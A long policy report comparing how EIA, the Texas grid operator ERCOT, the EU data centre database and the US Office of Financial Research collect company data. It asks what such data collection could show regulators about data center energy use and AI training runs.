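According to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the bill before the Senate vote, the reporting duty in section 2114 applies to "data center entities". These are electricity users, or groups of users in one place, whose primary purpose is to house equipment that processes, stores or transmits digital data. The definition includes AI training and inference (running a finished model), cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining, but excludes computers that merely support another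 business, such as the servers in a car factory.

This definition puts AI in the same category as web hosting and Bitcoin. A utility could hardly tell them apart, because it meters electricity and cannot see what its customer's chips are calculating. Other parts of the bill define data centers differently. For example, the rules that stop utilities from passing data centers' costs to other customers apply only above 20 megawatts, so the sales that utilities report to EIA may not match the sales those rules cover.

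The revised form has one legal advantage over EIA-872, because OMB cannot dispute the need for a revision that a statute orders. EIA-872 appears to rest on EIA's general powers, so EIA has to persuade OMB that the survey is necessary.

Grid regulators have also begun asking suppliers about individual customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, approved a proposal for utilities to report users of 50 megawatts or more to a registry of large loads, 商傳媒 reported. The registry is meant to keep the grid stable, so regulators need to know where each customer is and how much power it may draw.

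### Asking the facility or asking its supplier

EIA has not found any source that comprehensively measures data center energy use. Once both forms are running, it would have two partial sources.

| | Form EIA-872 | Revised Form EIA-861 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Data centers of 1 megawatt or more | Electricity utilities |
| What they can report | All energy used at the site, cooling, equipment | Electricity sold to data centers |
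| What they may miss | Sites that EIA fails to find | Power generated on site |
| Legal basis | EIA's general powers | An order from Congress |
| Publication | Aggregates only, under CIPSEA | EIA publishes existing sales figures by utility |

Utilities are easy to find, already file the form and have less reason than a data center to understate sales. But many data centers now generate their own power. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, cites an analysis by the research firm Cleanview that found at least 46 data centers doing this, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts. Most of that capacity must still be planned or under construction, because all US data centers together used 176 TWh in 2023, an average of only about 20 gigawatts. If even half of the 56 gigawatts is built, utility sales data would omit more electricity than the whole industry used in 2023.

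A data center can report its own generation to EIA only if EIA knows the data center exists. No public body licenses data centers the way the nuclear regulator licenses reactors, and EIA's list of 1,400 may have gaps, as its list of cryptocurrency miners probably did. Utility reports could help find the missing ones. If a rural utility reported large sales to data centers in an area where EIA had no respondents, staff would know to call the utility.

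EIA could also balance the two sets of figures, as it does with oil:

electricity used = electricity bought from utilities + electricity generated on site − electricity sent to the grid

Suppose the data centers in one region report using 10 TWh in a year, including 2 TWh from their own generators, and send none to the grid. They must have bought 8 TWh. If utilities there report selling 9 TWh to data centers, 1 TWh is unexplained. Some of it may have gone to sites below 1 megawatt, some to sites that EIA missed, and some may be a reporting error. This comparison would work best by region, because utilities would probably report their total sales to data centers, not each customer's purchases.

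Small utilities complicate this, because most of them file only the short version of the form in most years. A small cooperative could sell more electricity to one new data center than to all its other customers combined, and EIA would miss the sale unless it added the new question to the short form too.

The same cooperative would create a confidentiality problem. EIA publishes Form EIA-861 sales for each named utility. If it published sales to data centers this way, the figure for a utility with only one such customer would reveal that customer's consumption. EIA would have promised to keep that number secret if the data center had reported it on Form EIA-872. The agency would have to either withhold the utility's figure or accept that CIPSEA protects the number when the customer reports it but not when the utility does.

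### The Texas audit

Texas has asked its data centers for far more information than EIA has. In 2026 Governor Greg Abbott directed the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, to audit data centers' energy and water use. The questionnaire had more than 250 questions, including some on noise, tax breaks and the resources the projects will need. ERCOT said that 95 percent of the projects in the audit had responded, according to *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), a report carried by the Texas public radio station KEDT.

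That compares with 18 percent in EIA's earlier pilot. Texas data centers had good reason to cooperate because they depend on ERCOT for access to the grid and on the state for favorable laws. ERCOT had also promised them confidentiality, saying it would publish only an aggregated report. The response rate does not show how many of the 250 questions each project answered or whether the answers were accurate.

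ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects whether it could publish each project's energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates. By December 3, only six projects had indicated they were open to this. ERCOT's Chad Seely suggested that companies might not want to reveal their exact locations, so ERCOT replaced the coordinates with the county. He refused to let companies choose which facts to release, saying he did not want "an à la carte menu".

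Part of the reluctance may come from the way ERCOT asked. A company willing to publish its water use but not its electricity use had to say no. ERCOT also did not plan to publish a list of companies that declined, so companies lost nothing by refusing. The request also came after Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had promised a moratorium on new data centers and legislators had filed several bills to restrict them. Public Utility Commissioner Courtney Hjaltman told companies that publishing their answers would show they were good neighbors before the legislative session, but a company could equally fear that legislators would quote its figures in support of a moratorium.

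Even with these allowances, the gap between 95 percent and 1.5 percent is large. It suggests that data center companies will tell a public body a great deal if they trust it not to publish their answers, and that a voluntary public register would contain very little. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10, present its findings to the state's utility regulators on December 17, and release the consenting projects' answers in January.

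### The demand for site-level figures

National totals would not help the people who have complained most about data centers. A town worried about its wells needs to know how much water one site takes from them. A state regulator deciding who should pay for a new substation needs to know the electricity demand of the customer that made it necessary. A national average noise level would not help a resident bothered by the cooling fans.

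Some members of Congress therefore want site-level reports, and the strongest proposal would send them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead of EIA. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026, which Representative Don Beyer introduced in June with Representative Nanette Barragán, would require operators of sites above 50 megawatts that house AI training, inference or deployment to report every year on the "full range of environmental impacts". EPA would publish the reports except for confidential commercial information. Senator Ed Markey introduced a matching Senate bill. An earlier version from 2024 would only have set up a voluntary reporting system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

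The 2026 bill is weak on enforcement. EPA would first ask an operator that had not filed a report to do so, and could impose a penalty only once the report was six months overdue. The bill does not set the amount of the penalty and authorizes no extra money for the work. The exception for commercial information could also cover much of the required information, because companies usually treat their energy use data as proprietary. EPA would have to decide, site by site, whether a company's electricity consumption was a trade secret.

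Other proposals would collect similar facts in other ways:

- The Clean Cloud Act of 2025 would give EPA and EIA explicit authority to collect data on data centers' annual electricity consumption.
- A Senate proposal in the Congressional Record would have operators report energy and water use to their state, including projections for at least the next five years.
- Representative Greg Landsman plans a single large bill that would require disclosure of water use and ban secrecy agreements between developers and public officials, according to Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*.

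Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes on January 3 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House, and Barragán and Landsman both sit on the committee that handles energy. The industry's main trade group, the Data Center Coalition, has not opposed paying for power but objects to laws that single out data centers. Its president, Josh Levi, raised that objection to a House bill on electricity rates. EIA can reasonably reply that its own form does not single them out, since it already surveys refineries, factories and commercial buildings.

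The Texas figures support the statisticians' argument that companies answer more fully when their answers are kept confidential. But electricity consumption is less sensitive than most of what the antitrust lawyers wanted. The local utility already knows how much electricity a data center uses, and neighbors can see its substation from the road. EIA also already publishes most of its power plant data by plant.

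One compromise would be a public survey of each large site's annual electricity and water use, and a separate CIPSEA survey about servers, cooling and backup power. CIPSEA allows an agency to run both kinds. However, publishing some figures makes it easier to work out the confidential ones. If EIA published a state's total and the figures for each site above 50 megawatts, readers could subtract to find the combined use of the smaller sites. In a state with only one or two small sites, EIA would have to withhold the total.

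Very large sites can make it hard to publish state totals without revealing data about individual sites, even if there is no public register. Developers have proposed a data center in southern New Mexico, Project Jupiter, with 2,880 megawatts of its own generation, more than the main utility in central New Mexico has in total. If the project went ahead at that size, it would probably account for most of the state's data center electricity use, and EIA could not publish a total for New Mexico without nearly revealing the project's use.

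### What electricity use shows about AI

Electricity use sets a rough ceiling on how much computing a site can do. The training run described earlier occupies 10,000 chips for 60 days. Suppose that each chip, with its share of the server and network equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, and that cooling and other overhead add a quarter:

10,000 × 1.4 kW × 1.25 = 17.5 MW, and 17.5 MW × 1,440 hours ≈ 25 GWh (million kilowatt-hours)

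A site that drew 100 megawatts all year would use 876 GWh, enough for about 35 such runs. The same amount of electricity could also power one run 35 times as large, or no training at all if the site spent the year answering users' questions or hosting websites, so the annual total alone does not show whether a site trained models or how large the runs were.

The calculation also shows that EIA's threshold is low enough to capture sites that could train large AI models. A site with 1 megawatt of computing equipment could hold about 700 of these chips, which would need more than two years to complete the run. Any single site where a developer could train a large model in a few months would be far above the threshold, so the survey would cover it as long as EIA knew the site existed.

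Energy figures are more informative when EIA can combine them with data on the equipment. If a new generation of chips performs twice as many operations per unit of electricity, a site can double its computing without using more power, and electricity data alone would show no growth. The pilots' questions on server metrics could correct for this, although EIA has not said whether the national form would include them. Even with those answers, EIA would know the machines' capabilities but not how they were used.

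Ownership is a further obstacle because the company that runs the building is likely to fill in the form, and it may have no part in training models. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe is building a 1.2-gigawatt data center for OpenAI. At full power all year, it would use about 10.5 TWh, or 6 percent of what all US data centers used in 2023. Crusoe, not OpenAI, would probably file the form. An AI developer that rented capacity in ten buildings might never receive the form.

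The hourly figures that Warren and Hawley asked for would reveal more. A large training run keeps most of a cluster busy day and night, while demand for a chatbot tends to rise and fall with the working day. An analyst with a site's hourly consumption could probably guess when a long run began and ended, especially at a site that does little else. Companies would therefore fight hardest to keep hourly data secret. EIA plans to collect data once a year, which would hide most of these patterns from the agency.

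## The European Union's data centre database

The European Union (EU) already runs a compulsory annual survey like the one EIA is proposing. The first reports were due in September 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, collects the data through its energy department rather than Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The energy department also drafts the rules for data centers. In the first round, about a third of the expected sites reported, and roughly a quarter of those gave inconsistent figures.

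### Who must report, and what

Two laws create the reporting duty. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023), known as the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires member states, through national law, to make owners and operators publish information on their data centers' energy performance. It also requires the Commission to set up a European database that is publicly available "on an aggregated level". Data centers that serve only defense and civil protection are exempt. Operators had to publish the information from May 15, 2024, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive and Its Impact on Datacenters* (2025).

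The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details and binds operators directly, even if their country has not passed its own law. It covers data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. EIA's proposed threshold is twice as high and is based on design capacity rather than installed equipment. A large data center that is still nearly empty could therefore be covered by EIA's survey but not by the EU regulation.

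Operators file a separate report for each location. The first, covering 2023, was due by September 15, 2024, and since then the deadline has been May 15 for the previous calendar year. If a member state has its own reporting scheme, operators file there. Otherwise they report straight to the European database. The main items are:

- energy: total consumption, consumption by the computing equipment, and output from back-up generators
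- water: total intake, and how much of it is drinking water
- waste heat: its temperature, and the amount that someone outside the site reuses
- renewable energy: the amounts covered by certificates, by purchase contracts and by generation on site
- computing capacity: a performance score for the servers, and storage in petabytes
- data traffic in and out

The Commission calculates four ratios from the answers. The best known is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total energy use divided by the energy that the computing equipment uses. A site that uses 12 GWh, including 10 GWh for computing equipment, has a PUE of 1.2. The other ratios are water use per unit of computing energy, the share of energy reused as heat, and the share of energy from renewable sources.

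An agency interested in AI would care most about computing capacity, but this is the weakest item on the list. Operators have to report only equipment installed after June 6, 2024, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA). They report capacity as a score on a standard test of server performance. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), the European Commission's technical report on the first round, acknowledges that this measure may have been too vague and could not capture servers built around GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. The EU can compel companies to report computing capacity, but its unit of measurement does not work for AI. Training runs come under a separate law, the EU AI Act.

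### What follows from using an energy department

The Commission can see every answer, and each member state can see those from its own territory. Both must keep the answers of individual sites confidential, but the regulation does not limit how officials use the data. Its preamble says that the information should support "planning and decision making" by the Commission and member states. The regulation does not stop a national authority from consulting a data center's reported water use when the operator applies to expand, a use that a CIPSEA pledge would forbid. It also sets no penalty for an official who leaks an answer.

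Eurostat has only a marginal role. The regulation allows the reuse of "aggregated data" for European statistics and does not mention the site-level answers. Statisticians are trained to correct totals for missing and faulty returns, but they need the site-level answers to do this.

The energy department is using the reports as evidence to prepare minimum performance standards for data centers. Operators therefore report on their buildings to the office that will decide whether those buildings are good enough, much as oil companies once reported their costs to the US Federal Energy Administration.

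The arrangement lets the department see the whole range of sites and work out how many a given standard would affect, without asking another agency for the data. If the EU's main aim is to make data centers more efficient, a strict statistical pledge would get in the way. But the arrangement also gives a company with a poor ratio a reason to misreport it instead of improving the building, and the misreporting would be hard to catch.

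### Results of the first round

The Commission hired the consultancy EY and two research institutes, the Austrian Institute of Technology and the Borderstep Institute, to assess the 2024 returns. By June 20, 2025, nine months after the deadline, the database held reports from 770 of the estimated 2,199 data centers in the EU.

| Country | Estimated data centers | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
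| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Poland | 87 | 36 | 41% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Six countries had no usable reports. One of them, Estonia, sent ranges instead of figures for three sites, and the researchers left them out. Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta had one reporting site each, and Luxembourg had two.

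The 35 percent is not a true compliance rate, because nobody knows how many sites had to report. The researchers took their estimate of 2,199 sites largely from Data Center Map, a commercial directory that operators join voluntarily. The directory misses some sites and includes others below the 500-kilowatt reporting threshold. Only 608 of the 770 sites that reported were above the threshold. If all 2,199 were above it, the compliance rate would be 28 percent, and if many were below it, the rate would be higher than 35 percent. Even for Germany, the report gives two totals, 456 and 529, and using the larger one lowers the German share to 63 percent.

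The database also seems to have covered only a little over a fifth of the electricity used by EU data centers. The reporting sites consumed 19.8 GWh each on average, or about 15 TWh in all, while the International Energy Agency puts EU data center consumption at around 68 TWh in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*. The years differ by one and the 68 TWh includes small sites, but the gap is large enough that some of the largest sites are probably missing.

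The researchers judged 76.8 percent of the reporting sites reliable across four checks. More sites failed the check on full-load hours than any other. Full-load hours are the time a site would have to run at full power to use the energy it reported. Some operators' figures implied more than the 8,760 hours in a year, and others implied fewer than 50. Many sites also reported far too little computing power for their floor space. The report lists confusion over units among the likely causes. For example, an operator who typed "5" for 5 megawatts in a field that asked for kilowatts would be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

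These errors distort the averages. Sites reported an average of 17,075 kilowatts of installed computing power, which would use about 150 GWh if it ran all year. Average consumption was only 13 percent of that, which is implausibly low because data centres run day and night. The medians were 1,287 kilowatts and 8.0 GWh, or about 71 percent of the maximum, which is believable. A few greatly overstated power entries probably explain the difference. The researchers had only anonymized data and selected indicators, so they could flag impossible answers but, unlike EIA's staff, could not ask about them.

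Some indicators produced little usable data. Only 458 sites gave figures from which the researchers could calculate water efficiency, and only 67 reported reusing any heat. The data on renewable energy were more complete. The reported renewable share was 87 percent, nearly double the 45.3 percent for EU electricity as a whole. But about 70 percent of that renewable energy was claimed through guarantees of origin, certificates that a company can buy separately from its electricity.

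### What the Commission may publish

The regulation lets the European Commission publish the number of sites, total computing power, energy and water use, and the average ratios, for each country and for the EU. The Commission presents these aggregates on an online dashboard. Breakdowns by size or type of data center require at least three sites in the category, but the regulation sets no minimum for a national total, so Croatia's total for the first round would be the figures from its one reporting site. The researchers, however, treated countries with fewer than three sites as incomplete, and their chart of renewable shares covers 14 of the 27 member states.

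Three is also a low minimum, because the averages give more weight to sites that use more energy. Suppose that one site uses 90 GWh with a PUE of 1.2, and two others use 5 GWh each with a PUE of 1.6:

0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 1.24

Anyone who knows that one site dominates the category can infer its PUE almost exactly from the average. The technical report makes a similar point about Belgium, where a few large operators determine the water figure.

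### Why so many sites did not report

No member state could give the researchers a full count of the data centers on its territory. Without a list, an authority cannot send reminders or impose fines. EIA has a list of refineries, so it can see at once when one fails to file.

National governments were also late. In August 2024, a month before the first deadline, most had not written the directive into national law, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024). Operators still had to report, because the regulation applied directly. But the regulation contains no fines, so penalties have to come from national law, and governments that had not passed one probably had little means of penalising operators. Ireland struggled to set up a system for collecting the data. In its guidance, gov.ie's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability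 Performance Reporting Obligations*, the Irish government tells operators to report but describes the national law as still in preparation. Germany passed an energy efficiency law in 2023 that requires reports from sites above 300 kilowatts, and it had the highest share of any country, though it too sent its data late.

Another cause is the structure of the industry. About 54 percent of the reporting sites were colocation centers, which rent space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. Colocation operators often cannot see what their customers' machines do, and their contracts may forbid them to share what they can see. To account for this, the regulation let them estimate how much of their floor space the computing figures covered in the first two rounds. It also let them collect data from customers anonymously. Some operators had simpler problems, such as an upload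 page that failed when they submitted many sites at once.

The EU's 35 percent is between the 18 percent in EIA's early voluntary pilot and the 95 percent in the Texas audit. Most EU governments had made the survey compulsory in law but not in practice.

### The dispute over secrecy

The directive requires operators to publish their data, except where trade-secret and confidentiality law protects it. But the regulation makes every site-level answer in the database confidential, on the ground that disclosure would affect commercial interests, whether or not a particular figure is a secret. This includes even a site's name and location, so outsiders cannot tell from the database which operators have reported.

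Operators formally still have to publish much of the same information themselves under national law, so a site's energy consumption could appear on its own website while the Commission keeps it confidential. How much the public sees depends on the country. *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026), by Uptime Institute, a firm that researches and certifies data centers, reports that the Netherlands was the first member state to publish its data and did so more openly than any other.

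Companies have pressed for stronger protection. At a meeting in Brussels before the third round, EUDCA and national trade associations discussed safeguards for commercially sensitive information and asked for uniform rules across member states. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* names confidentiality and commercial sensitivity as the most notable difficulty with the reporting rules. The blanket secrecy rule evidently did not reassure everyone, because Uptime Institute says confidentiality concerns also compromised the 2025 round. Companies may doubt that all 27 governments will keep the data secret, or they may worry about what the governments will do with it.

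Researchers object that they cannot check unpublished figures. The Dutch release supports their objection, since Uptime Institute says it exposed persistent problems with data quality. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, which worked on the Commission's assessment, described a significant gap between policy goals and available data, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. The Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for a greener internet, points out in *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* that the Commission receives information that may never be made public.

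The regulation classes the answers in advance as confidential under the EU's laws on access to documents and to environmental information, so a reporter who asks the Commission for one site's electricity use faces a presumption of refusal. EU access law allows disclosure of commercial secrets when there is an overriding public interest, but the reporter would have to make that case, probably for one site at a time.

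The objectors' argument is stronger for electricity and water totals than for server capacity and data traffic, which reveal more about a company's business. The regulation protects all four equally.

### Labels and minimum standards

The Commission plans to publish a rating for each site. It consulted on a draft in March and April 2026 and planned to present the scheme on June 3, but postponed it amid a dispute over nuclear power, according to *EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism* (Giordano and Pollet, 2026). It published a revised draft in July and adopted the rules on September 21. The final version adds indicators for nuclear energy and a combined ratio for low-emission energy, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres*. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then had two months to object. On November 9, Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency*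 (2026) still gave August 15, 2027, as the expected start date for the first labels.

The database will generate the labels automatically each year from operators' reports, with classes for energy and water efficiency. Other site-level data will stay confidential, and the scheme does not provide for publishing a site's total electricity use, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), a Greek news report. A town could learn how efficiently a data center uses water but not how much it uses.

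Publishing ratios does not hide size completely. If a newspaper learned from the local water company that a site took 60,000 cubic metres in a year, and the site's label implied 0.5 cubic metres per MWh of computing energy and a PUE of 1.2, it could estimate the total:

60,000 ÷ 0.5 = 120,000 MWh, and 120,000 MWh × 1.2 = 144 GWh

A label that shows only a class would give a range instead of a single figure.

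The labels may improve the data, because a published rating gives rivals and customers a reason to question a figure that looks too good. Member states will also have time to check the reports before the database issues labels. However, the scheme does not deal with the weakness that matters most for AI. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) says the spring draft ignored the efficiency of the computing equipment. A site full of idle servers could still earn a good rating if its cooling was efficient.

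On the day of adoption, the industry association CCIA objected on different grounds in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026). The technical report gives this complaint some support, since operators in Greece find it harder to reach a low PUE than operators in the Nordic countries, where cold air does much of the cooling.

The Commission is also consulting until December 14 on minimum standards for new and retrofitted data centers, and expects to adopt them in the second quarter of 2027, before it issues any labels. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called performance standards premature and wanted a phased approach based on better evidence. The evidence is limited partly because the industry's operators did not report, so accepting this argument would reward them for not reporting. But standards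 based on the first round's averages would rely on figures that the Commission's own researchers said to treat with caution.

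## The Office of Financial Research

The Office of Financial Research (OFR), a small office in the US Treasury, collects data from individual financial firms to help officials spot dangers before they spread. It is the nearest existing model for an agency that would watch AI training runs for signs of risk. OFR publishes statistics, but unlike a statistical agency, it gives company-level data to regulators who can act against the company.

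### Why Congress created it

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, officials could not tell who would lose money. The Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of Lehman's debt, a small sum by Wall Street standards, and could not repay its investors in full. It was a money market fund, which makes short-term loans and whose investors expect to get back every dollar they put in. The Office of Financial Research's *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions* (2024) cites a study that found another 20 money market funds in similar trouble the same week.

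Regulators had faced the same problem ten years earlier with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund (a private investment fund that often borrows heavily). It borrowed from and lent to 75 firms. Each firm knew its own position with the fund, but many reportedly did not know how much the fund owed in total, and nobody could add up the positions.

Congress created two bodies in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to close such gaps. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, chaired by the Treasury Secretary, brings together the heads of the main financial regulators to look for threats to the financial system as a whole. The Office of Financial Research (OFR) supplies the Council and its members with data and research.

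### What it can demand

The U.S. Code's *Organizational structure; responsibilities of primary programmatic units* allows OFR to require reports from any financial company so that it can assess whether a market, an activity or the company itself threatens the country's financial stability. OFR must first coordinate with the company's regulator and, whenever possible, rely on data that the regulator already has.

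If a company refuses to provide data, the director can issue a subpoena, according to the U.S. Code's *Purpose and duties of the Office*. The director must first find in writing that OFR needs the data and has coordinated with the regulator. A court can order the company to comply and punish it for contempt if it still refuses. The subpoena provision does not include daily fines like EIA's, but many of the companies also answer to regulators on the Council, so they have other reasons to cooperate.

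OFR can also standardize the data that other financial regulators collect. If a regulator has not adopted a standard within three years, OFR may apply it directly to the companies that regulator oversees.

OFR's confidentiality rules are looser than CIPSEA's. Agencies that receive OFR's data must protect them at least as well as OFR does and cannot pass them on without the Council's permission. The law also requires the Treasury Secretary to bar OFR employees who have seen confidential company data from working for or advising any financial company for a year after they leave. This rule addresses what employees remember, which CIPSEA's penalties for leaking do not. An AI agency would probably need a similar rule, because the few developers it surveyed would also be the most likely to hire its staff.

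### The loans that regulators could not see

In a repurchase agreement, or repo, one firm sells securities to another for cash and agrees to buy them back later, often the next day. This is in effect a loan with the securities as collateral. The lender usually advances less than the securities are worth, and the difference is called the haircut.

A small haircut allows a lot of borrowing. Suppose a hedge fund has $5 million of its own and lenders ask for a 5 percent haircut:

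$5 million ÷ 0.05 = $100 million of bonds

If the lenders raise the haircut to 10 percent, the same $5 million supports only $50 million of bonds. The fund must then find another $5 million or sell half its holdings. If many funds have to sell at once, bond prices fall and other borrowers come under pressure. A German news report, *Rekordanteil an US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), quotes a consultant who says hedge funds often hold positions worth 20 or more times their own money in a popular trade that exploits small price gaps between Treasury bonds and futures contracts on them.

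Some repos go through a clearing house, which stands between the two firms and takes on the risk that either fails to pay. Some use a custodian that holds the securities. Firms can also deal directly with each other without using either, which the 2024 rule calls non-centrally cleared bilateral repo, or uncleared repo for short. Regulators had data on individual transactions in every part of the market except this one.

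The Council called for a permanent repo collection in 2016, and OFR adopted a rule for centrally cleared repo in 2019. In September 2019, repo interest rates spiked. In March 2020, hedge funds had to unwind some of their trades and the Treasury market seized up. In both episodes, regulators could not see a substantial part of the borrowing.

### From nine volunteers to a rule

In 2022 OFR persuaded nine dealers to supply data voluntarily. Dealers trade securities and act as go-betweens in the repo market. Some of the nine had bank owners, some did not, and some had foreign parents. OFR may have stopped at nine to avoid paperwork clearance.

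OFR learned from the pilot what records dealers kept and how to format the questions, but could not use it to measure the market. OFR later expected about 40 firms to meet its reporting threshold, more than four times the number in the pilot. A hedge fund that borrowed from two of the volunteers and ten other dealers would have looked like a modest borrower because the pilot data left out its loans from the other ten.

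OFR proposed a mandatory collection in January 2023, took comments for 60 days and published the final rule in May 2024. It covers two groups:

- securities brokers and dealers that borrow at least $10 billion in uncleared repo, on an average day over a quarter
- other financial companies with more than $1 billion in assets that borrow at least $10 billion from firms that are not brokers or dealers

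Loans that a company guarantees for others count toward both thresholds. A company can stop reporting only after four consecutive quarters below the threshold, so cutting its borrowing for a few weeks does not end its obligation to report.

OFR expected the 40 or so firms to account for more than 90 percent of transactions by volume. Their share is so high because a dealer must report both its lending and its borrowing and name the other party. A hedge fund therefore appears in the data through its dealers, even if it never files a report. An AI agency could learn about developers from cloud providers in the same way, at least where developers rent their computing.

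Each firm files by 11 a.m. on the next business day and reports 32 items for every loan, including the lender and borrower, the amount, the interest rate, the end date, the securities and the haircut. OFR estimated that this would take each firm three hours a day, or 756 hours a year, and cost it $99,076. The 756 hours are about 87 times what EIA expects a data center to spend on its new annual form.

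The dealers began reporting in December 2024. OFR gave the other companies until June 30, 2025, three months longer than planned, according to *OFR extends NCCBR compliance date* (2025).

### What the companies objected to

OFR received more than 30 comment letters, and most supported the collection. Nobody objected to the $10 billion threshold. The disputes were about definitions, and several would recur in a survey of AI training.

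Fund managers wanted OFR to apply the thresholds to each fund separately, because each fund is legally responsible for its own loans. OFR refused because managers often negotiate haircuts for all their funds together. An AI developer could make the same argument about subsidiaries that each train part of a model.

OFR also had to decide what counted as a repo. It had planned to leave out sell/buy-back agreements, which have nearly the same effect under a different contract. After a commenter pointed out how similar their paperwork had become to that of repos, OFR included them, partly to stop firms from avoiding the survey by relabeling their loans. It included loans settled abroad for the same reason.

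OFR dropped one question after two commenters objected. It had wanted to ask how firms offset their repo positions against other trades with the same party, because this can hide how thin a lender's protection is. The commenters said that firms do not record this trade by trade and would each interpret the question differently. OFR said it might collect the information another way.

The comment period and the pilot probably made the rule easier to accept. EIA had held neither before it surveyed the cryptocurrency miners. The financial firms also had less to lose than the miners, since most of the firms already reported to regulators.

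### One code for each firm

To add up one borrower's loans, OFR has to recognize the borrower in reports from different dealers. One dealer may write a fund's full legal name while another abbreviates it, and funds with the same manager often have similar names. Under the rule, OFR therefore collects each party's Legal Entity Identifier, an international code unique to one legal entity.

If five dealers each lend a fund $6 billion and record the loans under the fund's code, a computer can match the five entries and find that the fund owes $30 billion. Otherwise, a clerk would have to decide whether five slightly different names meant the same fund.

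A firm pays $50 for a code and $40 a year to keep it. According to the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*, the number of codes issued worldwide rose from about 2.0 million in 2021 to 3.1 million in 2025. Some parties to repos don't have a code, so OFR also collects names. The code identifies a legal entity, but officials need more information to tell whether two entities have the same owner.

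No similar code exists for AI developers, clusters or training runs. If a developer rented chips from three cloud providers for one run, an agency would need the providers to use the same label for the run. Otherwise the agency might record three smaller runs, each below the reporting threshold.

### What the data have shown

OFR says the collection added more than $5 trillion of repo to the $7 trillion that regulators could already see. In its 2024 rule, OFR put uncleared repo at $2.3 trillion at the end of 2021. Some of the difference between the $5 trillion and the $2.3 trillion is growth, but the two figures may also count loans differently. *Biggest Borrowers & Lenders in the $13.5-Trillion Repo Market* (Richter, 2026) reports, from an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, that hedge funds' borrowing in the whole repo market rose from $1.1 trillion to $3.0 trillion in the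 three years to July 2025. If most of the difference is growth, uncleared repo roughly doubled while regulators had no daily view of it.

The public sees only anonymized, aggregated or masked figures, some on websites that OFR keeps up to date. OFR's earlier collection on cleared repo is also directly useful to financial firms. Kutler (2026) notes in *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* that it contributes data to the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, a benchmark interest rate that the New York Fed publishes.

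The data may soon cover less of the market. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, adopted rules that would move most Treasury repo to a clearing house. OFR expected those rules to cut the number of reporting firms from 40 to between 6 and 15. Those firms would account for 56 to 75 percent of the loans that remained uncleared, and OFR expected these loans to be the riskier ones. A fixed reporting threshold can miss more of a market as the market changes, and AI training is changing faster than repo.

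### Data that supervisors can use

OFR must make its data available to the Council's members "as necessary to support their regulatory responsibilities". If data on five dealers' loans show that one fund has borrowed $30 billion with almost no haircut, OFR can give the names to the Federal Reserve and the SEC, which can then question the dealers or examine their controls. A statistical agency bound by a CIPSEA pledge could publish only a total that concealed the fund.

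OFR cannot order a fund to borrow less. Its rule-making power covers only data, so its findings matter only if a regulator acts on them. A similar arrangement for AI would solve the problem of agency staff noticing an undisclosed training run but being unable to report it. But it would need a regulator with authority over AI developers, as the Federal Reserve has over banks.

Firms usually answer less candidly when an agency shares their data. This is probably less of a problem for OFR than it would be for EIA, because a repo has two parties and a dealer that misstates a loan may contradict the other party's records. But OFR does not require the two firms to use a common number for each loan, so it has to match the reports itself.

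Companies have complained that OFR exceeded its authority and exposed their data to hackers, although Kutler reports that OFR has never had a breach. Another part of the Treasury, its financial crimes bureau, took some systems offline in November 2026 after an intruder got in, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. OFR plans to rely more on shared Treasury services as its staff shrinks, so the security of the wider department may matter more to the firms that report to it.

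### A protected budget and a shrinking staff

On paper, OFR has more financial independence than EIA. Fees on large banks fund it, so it does not need an annual appropriation from Congress. The U.S. Code's *Office of Financial Research established* gives the director a six-year term and "sole discretion" over how to do the job. No official can require the director to submit congressional testimony for review beforehand.

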